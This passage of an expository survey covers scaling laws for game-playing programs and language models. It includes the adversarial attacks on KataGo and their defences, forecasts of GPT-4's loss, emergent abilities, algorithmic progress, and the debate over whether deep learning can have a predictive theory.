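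The two exponents also imply that the best network size grows as training compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.63. If the rule held for Go, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small, and DeepMind could have trained a stronger program with the same compute by using a network up to a hundred times as large. Neumann and Gros caution that Go is a much larger game and that DeepMind used a different kind of network. A smaller network also runs faster during play. DeepMind had no such rule to consult when it built AlphaGo Zero, which won despite the size of its network.

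Neumann and Gros also tested their Connect Four networks on positions from random games, using a program that gives the correct result of every position. The findings bear on the generalisation bounds: the value networks' error hardly changed with size and rose again for the largest networks, although these were by far the strongest players. Nobody could have predicted from those errors alone which program would win.

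The choice of positions probably explains this. A later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), ranked positions by how often they came up in the programs' own games, and the larger networks were clearly more accurate on these. Average error can be a good guide to strength if it is measured on positions that players actually reach, but those positions vary with the players.

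### Common positions, and larger networks that play worse

The 2024 study also tried to explain the regular curves, starting from Zipf's law, a pattern first noticed in word frequencies. In its simplest form, the second most common item appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Positions in AlphaZero's games roughly follow this pattern, mostly because of the way games branch. If players chose at random among seven moves at each turn, every game would include the starting position, one in seven would include any given position after the first move, and one in 49 any given position after the second. At each turn there would be seven times as many positions, each a seventh as common, so a position's frequency would be roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

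If a network learns the most common positions first and each takes up a fixed amount of capacity, a larger network also learns rarer positions, which matter less and less. Improvement would therefore slow in a regular way as networks grow. Other researchers had proposed this idea for language models, and Neumann and Gros found some support for it in games. Their networks' error was lowest on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to calculate. When they changed how randomly the programs chose moves, the pattern of position frequencies and the scaling exponent changed together.

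The theory doesn't yet fit well enough to make predictions, though. In its simplest form, the avoidable error falls as *n*^(1−α), where *n* is the number of things the network has learned and α is the exponent in Zipf's law. The error falls only if α is above 1, but in the programs' training games α was between 0.8 and 1.0. Board positions are only a rough stand-in for the separate skills a network learns. Neumann and Gros say that nobody has a complete theory of scaling in reinforcement learning.

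The regular curves can also reverse. In checkers and in Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds from pits, playing strength rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Other Oware networks, trained with different settings, became stronger, so the fall did not come from reaching perfect play.

In 2022, Neumann and Gros had seen this only in Oware and an invented game, and they suspected it happened because they presented the board to the network as whole numbers instead of yes-or-no values. Two years later they proposed a different explanation. In both Oware and checkers, players keep removing pieces, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions become very common in the training data, although they are easy to play and matter little. In Oware, the larger networks judged endings better and openings worse, and the largest network improved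 at openings early in training and then got worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that networks forget openings more easily than endings because the estimated value of an opening keeps changing as play improves, while the result of an ending is nearly settled.

On this account, Go should not have the problem, because its games usually end with a crowded board. That prediction would have been useful before AlphaGo, but nobody had the theory then, and its proposed cause is still a hypothesis. Removing the late positions from the training data does not fix the problem in Oware. Without a tested explanation, a forecaster who has seen a smooth curve for small Oware networks cannot know where it will turn down.

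### Beating a superhuman program without playing well

These measurements all concern average strength, and a program that plays well on average can still make terrible mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search.

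The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on the board. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The team then added a hand-written rule about passing to KataGo, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program. So they trained another adversary against that version.

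The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

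Yet the adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, even though amateurs lose to professionals and KataGo beats the best professionals. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle because they rest on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent is strong.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. The trick also worked against several other leading programs. People had played and studied with KataGo for about three years before this, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

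A guarantee would set an upper limit on how much any opponent could gain against a program. A successful adversary like this one proves that the limit must be at least as high as what the adversary gained. A failed attack doesn't establish a limit, because a better attack may exist. The attack on KataGo also makes the self-play theorems' focus on the position a program misjudges most look less excessive, since an opponent can steer the game towards such positions. KataGo's average error in self-play did not reveal them.

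### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where this kind of attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different version of the same attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries.

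The simplest defence was Wu's, which by then included more positions and more training. Another used nine rounds of training, in which an adversary learned to beat the defender and the defender then learned to resist it. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and gradually combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings.

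| Program under attack | KataGo-style simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
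| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. A different adversary attacked each network, so the results don't show that the May 2024 network was weaker than the December one. All the attacks in the table used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that does not involve rings, in which the December network gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. That adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations but won less often against deeper search.

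The transformer result rules out the older design as the only cause. The design does seem to matter somewhat, because another 2024 study, *ResTNet*, combined the two designs and substantially reduced the success rate of a ring attack from an average of about 70%. Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be responsible. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side exploits it. Idealised forms of self-play provably end in play that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently had not reached that point.

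The defences gave some protection. After the nine rounds, one new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one attack also took little compute once the defender had seen it, but what the defender learned about one kind of ring did not carry over to others that people find no harder to handle. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so a way of generating varied attacks with less compute might eventually make a program safe in practice. The evidence for its safety would still come from testing, which cannot prove that the next attack would fail.

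### The match of July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4½ points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, describes that win as the first by a professional over KataGo in an official game. Shin won the third game by 11½ points, as 권 reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (2026).

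Other conditions also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. The handicap was worth about 17 points, and in the second game he tried to protect it by choosing a long opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

The match involved ordinary good play, so it is evidence about the average gap between KataGo and the best human, which seems to be around two stones at that speed. It did not test whether the newest networks still evaluate rings incorrectly.

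## Scaling laws in language models and attempts to derive them

Jones borrowed his method of predicting results on large Hex boards from small ones from research on language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. This first stage of training, called pretraining, uses huge amounts of text. Companies then train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, to produce assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

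For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. An average loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−1.94), or about 14%. Researchers sometimes quote the perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 7, the same as for a model that always chooses among seven equally likely tokens.

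### What an exponent implies

In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published the first broad study of scaling, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition with different amounts of data. In each case the error followed a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplied the error by another fixed factor. The exponents lay between about 0.07 and 0.35. Learning theory had suggested 0.5, because some generalisation bounds shrink as one over the square root of the amount of data, and nobody could explain the difference. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but did not seem to change the exponent.

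In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured language models in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. As long as nothing else held the model back, the loss was proportional to

(data)^(−0.095), (model size)^(−0.076) and (compute)^(−0.050).

With an exponent of 0.050, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The loss fell very slowly, but it did so regularly over more than seven orders of magnitude, which made the trend useful for planning.

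Kaplan's team also used the laws to work out how to spend a budget, and concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models rather than more text. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and got a different answer, which was to increase both in equal proportion. They fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

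where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Gopher's limited size added 0.05 to its loss and its limited data added 0.25, so it was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann's team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which makes its predicted loss about 0.06 lower. Chinchilla did perform better, answering 67.5% of the MMLU exam questions correctly against Gopher's 60%.

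The exponents are less certain than the smooth curves suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published graph and got a data exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.28. With that exponent, ten times as much data would reduce the data term by 57% rather than 48%. The paper also found that the original margins of error were far too narrow.

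### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI made the clearest advance prediction with such a formula. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted

loss = *a* × (compute)^*b* + *c*,

with *b* negative and *c* as the floor. The small models used at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any results from it, the team used the curve to predict the final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The result landed almost exactly on the curve.

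No theorem about AlphaGo came close to this prediction. It is also more impressive than fitting a curve to known results, since extending a curve by a factor of 10,000 can easily go wrong. But OpenAI announced the prediction together with the result and published neither the fitted constants nor the amount of compute, so outsiders could not check the details.

The forecast was also conditional. It predicted how well GPT-4 would perform if OpenAI used a certain amount of compute in a certain way. Nobody in 2015 could have used it to predict that a company would do this by 2022, or that a network design worth the money would exist.

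### Deriving the exponent from the text

OpenAI did not need to know why its exponent had a particular value. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues calculated an exponent from measurable properties of the text, which no earlier theory had done for modern language models. Their theory applies when only the amount of text limits performance.

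Cagnetta and colleagues started from the fact that nearby words are related. "Butter" is much more common right after "peanut" than elsewhere, but "peanut" is less useful for predicting the word twenty places later. To measure this, they counted how often each pair of tokens occurs *n* places apart and subtracted the count expected by chance. The strength of the remaining correlation falls roughly as *n*^(−β).

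A model can learn such a correlation only if it stands out from coincidence. In a sample of *P* tokens, coincidences produce apparent correlations of about 1/√*P*. The correlation at distance *n* stands out when *n*^(−β) is larger than that, so the furthest distance from which a model can use information is about

*n*\* = *P*^(1/(2β)).

More text therefore lets the model make use of words further back. This helps because a reader who has seen more of a passage can guess the next token better. Some uncertainty always remains, but the part above that floor falls as *n*^(−γ), where *n* is now the number of earlier tokens the reader has seen. Putting *n*\* in place of *n* gives

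avoidable loss ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β (how fast correlations fade with distance) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ (how fast uncertainty falls with context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
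| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Gain in usable context from ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Fall in avoidable loss from ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

They then trained models from scratch on samples of different sizes and measured how fast the loss fell. For TinyStories, the measured exponent was compatible with the prediction when they fitted up to ten of the first twelve points on the curve. For WikiText, it was compatible when they fitted all eight points. Some disagreement at the largest sizes was to be expected, because the models could read only a limited number of tokens at once and the theory assumes that this limit doesn't matter.

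Cagnetta and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, plotting a separate learning curve for each context length instead of the average. These curves look very different because predictions from a long context start improving only after a lot of training data. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by *n*^γ and dividing each amount of data by *n*^(2β) should make the curves coincide. They nearly did, and in most cases the match got visibly worse with values of β or γ outside the measured ranges. The exception, which the team doesn't explain, was one model design on TinyStories, where a β of 0.6–0.7 gave a better match than the measured 0.88.

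The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, so its performance is limited by how far that reach extends. The team checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and the errors there fell faster than the overall law. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and older statistical methods. The formula therefore relies on one fact about deep networks that nobody has derived from the text.

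A 2020 result from Kaplan's team fits this account well. The team compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context to use.

### How much the derivation could forecast

Counting pairs of words is enough to measure β, but γ is harder. There are far too many possible contexts of even ten tokens to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues trained language models and used the losses of the one trained on the most data. They measured γ by comparing context lengths at one data size and then predicted how loss changes with data size, so the method isn't circular. The values also agreed across several network designs. But a forecaster couldn't use this method to find the exponent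 before training anything, because measuring γ requires training the largest model, and its loss would then already be known.

The tests were also small, with a longest usable context of a few tens of tokens. Leading models can process more than 100,000 tokens at once and train on trillions. In WikiText, the correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the team used only the rate for shorter distances. By the same reasoning, the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts.

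Even a correct exponent may be too imprecise. The uncertainty range for the WikiText exponent is 0.116 to 0.166. Over a 10,000-fold increase in data, an exponent of 0.116 would leave 34% of the avoidable loss, while 0.166 would leave 22%. The theory also predicts only the slope of the curve, so someone would still have to train a few models to find its height.

The effect of model size needs a separate explanation. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives one for a toy model that predicts each word from the previous word alone and passes all its information through a bottleneck of width *N*. The paper assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent α. If α is above 1, the equations imply that the error due to the bottleneck falls as *N*^(1−α), the same formula that Neumann and Gros tried on board positions. If α is below 1 and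 the vocabulary is very large, widening the bottleneck barely helps until *N* is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary.

Enoch and Dohmatob measured an α of about 0.94 in two collections of real text, slightly inside the range where the clean power law breaks down. Their predicted curves still matched their experiments closely, because the full equations also cover vocabularies of ordinary size. The match is good evidence that they solved the toy model correctly, but weaker evidence about transformers, which base their predictions on much more than the previous word.

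They also point out that too little data, too small a model and unfinished training can all produce similar curves. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which power laws appeared even though the data contained none. A straight line on a logarithmic graph is therefore poor evidence for any particular explanation. Calculating the right exponent from separate measurements is much better evidence, and that is the main achievement of the work on TinyStories and WikiText.

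### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A curve fitted to small models predicts a large one only if the large one is trained equally well. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high may make the loss rise sharply. The best value normally changes with the size of the network, and trying twenty values on the largest run would take too much compute.

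Theory has helped explain how the effect of a training step depends on a network's width. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. At the start the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and their sum grows only as √*n*, where *n* is the number of units below. A training step changes all the weights in directions that lower the loss, so the effects of these changes add up in proportion to *n*. At the same learning rate, one step therefore changes the signals about 16 times as much in a network 16 times as wide.

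Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed a method to compensate for this, called maximal update parametrisation, or μP. With Adam, the most common training algorithm, μP divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the width and adjusts the initial weights and the output layer to match. Each training step then has about the same effect at any width. If a learning rate of 0.01 works best for the inner layers of a network 256 units wide, the corresponding rate for a network 16 times as wide (4,096 units) is 0.01/16, or 0.000625.

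*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tuned the settings of a model with 40 million weights and converted them for use in one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run.

Engineers could get correct instructions from this theory before an expensive run, which they could not get from the bounds for AlphaGo's methods. The derivation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the team needed experiments to show that settings also carry over to deeper networks and longer training. Engineers must still find the small model's best learning rate by trial, and the theory doesn't predict how good the large model will be. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count μP among the signs that such a theory is emerging.

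### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A smooth fall in a language model's loss doesn't guarantee smooth progress in the abilities people usually care about, such as doing arithmetic or writing a working program.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected examples, including a set of arithmetic problems on which versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the score jumped at 13 billion weights. Other models had similar jumps at different sizes.

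Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks on a graph like a sudden new ability.

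"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. Scoring GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens turned the sudden jumps as models grew into steady improvement.

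This is a convincing argument that a jump in the score need not reflect a jump inside the network. The jump still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. With fine enough measurements of small models, forecasters can see progress before the headline score moves, but to predict that score they also need to know how the progress translates into it.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from small models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It did this by extrapolating the average logarithm of the chance of solving a problem. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI chose to display and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

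The same report describes a trend that reversed with GPT-4. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on hindsight neglect, a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, whereas anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected it to do even worse.

### How often task scores can be extrapolated

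Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explained in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30. It is marked right if the other three options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrong if they get 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't predict the score from that loss alone.

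Studies disagree widely on how well such forecasts work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on 46 tasks and found that only 39% followed a predictable trend. On the others, scores were noisy, jumped, went up and down, or fell as the models improved. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different collection of text, could change the trend completely.

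Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) were more successful in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a set of small models with about 1% of the compute used for two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They first predicted each target model's loss on the correct answers, then used that loss to predict its test scores. The forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

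Errors in the first step of this procedure carry over into the second. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2025) extrapolated the logarithm of accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss. This predicted accuracy on several popular tests better than the two-step method did, for models with up to 17 billion weights. The simplest version works only if the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed.

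The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. A team can often make good forecasts if it designs its own series of models, varies only their size, and chooses tests on which small models already do better than chance. Lourie's team studied a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody had picked for being predictable. A company planning its next model is in the first team's position for tests it already uses, but Lourie's findings are more relevant to abilities that nobody has thought to test.

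### Training that the loss does not measure

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures showing that loss and ability are only loosely connected across several years of real models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but says it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

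The figures for OpenAI's models come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores are from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points at nearly the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan interprets this to mean that a given loss sets a rough minimum for a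 model's abilities but no maximum.

The two measures also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later.

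Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The loss falls more in nine months at the new rate than in five years at the old one. Radar Digital reports that measures of ability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

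A forecaster who knew all these losses in advance would still have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Reinforcement learning may have usable scaling laws of its own. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. From the early part of one run, they correctly predicted how it would continue up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But they measured success on new problems of the same kind as those in training, so such a curve would not show whether a model trained on mathematics would also become better at law.

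### Better algorithms move the curve

All of these laws hold the method fixed, but researchers keep improving it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes these improvements as shifting the whole curve that links compute to ability, so that a later model reaches the same level with less compute. A law fitted to today's models predicts what more compute would do with today's method, but it doesn't account for later improvements to the method.

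Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. At that rate, compute efficiency rises 2.8-fold in a year and 23-fold in three years. With Kaplan's 2020 exponent of 0.050, the loss after three years would be about 14% lower than predicted by a law that ignored this gain. But the estimate's uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, so the three-year gain could be anywhere from 6-fold to almost 150-fold.

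*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which compares models by their scores on many tests, gives a newer and even higher estimate of the gain: about six times a year, or 216 times in three years. The two estimates cover different periods and measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure by experiment. They trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better models and training methods a 3.7-fold gain, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They used only public methods, left out reinforcement learning and trained with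 at most 10^19 operations, so the leading companies may well have gained more.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that better model designs mattered little. Much of the design work made very large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and experiments on small models can't detect this benefit.

Some gains also depend on scale, so no single number can describe them. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM with 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient with 10^17. Extrapolating to the compute used for the first transformer in 2017 gives 91 times. These figures are consistent with an advantage that grows with the cube root of compute. A researcher who had compared the two designs only on tiny models would have badly underestimated the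 transformer, and a scaling law fitted to LSTMs would have had the wrong slope as well as the wrong height for transformers.

Anthropic's figures suggest that this kind of progress now matters more than the growth of compute. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in abilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the very largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models.

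Kaplan adds that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Forecasters outside Anthropic therefore didn't know how much the algorithms had improved or how much compute to put into the formula.

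## The dispute over whether a predictive theory is possible

Companies can forecast a language model's loss from a fitted curve without knowing why the curve has that shape. Some researchers expect that a theory will one day explain the shape, and perhaps predict results that nobody can yet extrapolate. Others think most of that theory already exists, and still others think there will never be one. Go at the end of 2014 is a good test of these views, because the move-prediction papers had just come out but nobody knew whether a network could judge who was winning.

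### The charge of alchemy

In a lecture in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* summarises his complaint that researchers don't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another.

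Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they mainly wanted better experiments, though this sounds like a demand for more mathematics. One of their examples concerns gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent trains it well. A method that trains the same network faster may then do worse on new data, because the engineers fitted the design to gradient descent. Comparing the two methods on that network is therefore weak evidence of which is better in general.

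One of their own examples needed the same care. They had described a training run that failed after a small change in rounding. A colleague later traced the failure to an ordinary bug, in which the software rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and therefore divided by zero.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the word "alchemy" insulting and Rahimi's message wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory of how they work, because theorists prefer simple problems until a complicated one becomes useful. He also thought insisting on theory had already done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

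In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and said the problem was teaching, because newcomers see only whole models working. He wanted simple experiments and theorems to explain the parts. He and LeCun disagreed less about whether to build things without a theory than about how much effort should go into explaining them.

LeCun's view would have been good advice for Go in 2014, because nobody could prove that a value network would work and DeepMind was right to try one. But it would have been equally good advice for ideas that failed, so a forecaster couldn't have used it to estimate the chance of success. Following Rahimi's request would have helped more. Someone could have run the same search program with a series of move-prediction networks that differed only in accuracy, and measured how much each gain in accuracy improved the program's play, much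 as DeepMind later did. The experiment still wouldn't have shown whether a value network could work.

### What theory added to engines and aircraft

LeCun's examples of inventions that preceded their theory were the telescope (optics), the steam engine (thermodynamics), the aeroplane (aerodynamics), radio (information theory) and the computer (computer science). The last two are weak examples because some of the relevant theory came first. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism predicted radio waves about twenty years before Hertz produced them, and Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

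The steam engine fits LeCun's claim better. Engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published his analysis of them in 1824. His reasoning led to a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work,

1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that uses steam at 150 °C and releases its waste heat at 30 °C can convert at most 28%. Engineers could now tell how much room for improvement was left, and that hotter steam would create more. They could also dismiss designs that promised to beat the limit. The formula doesn't say how close to the limit a particular engine will come, and nobody could have used it to predict the first engine.

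Aircraft designers relied on experiments before they had much theory. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, the kind of simple experiment Rahimi was asking for. Simon and colleagues also use the steam engine and the aeroplane as precedents, and add that aerodynamic theory later led to better aircraft and a deeper understanding of how birds fly.

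These precedents suggest that a theory of deep learning could be very useful and still arrive too late to predict the first successes. But they are a poor guide to whether an untried method will work, because every method on the list worked. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a comment on the dispute by someone who teaches cryptography, points out that alchemists made significant practical discoveries too. But no chemical recipe could have turned lead into gold, and the alchemists had no theory from which they could have worked this out. Somebody in 2014 could not have learned from this history whether a value network for Go would work.

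### A mechanics of learning

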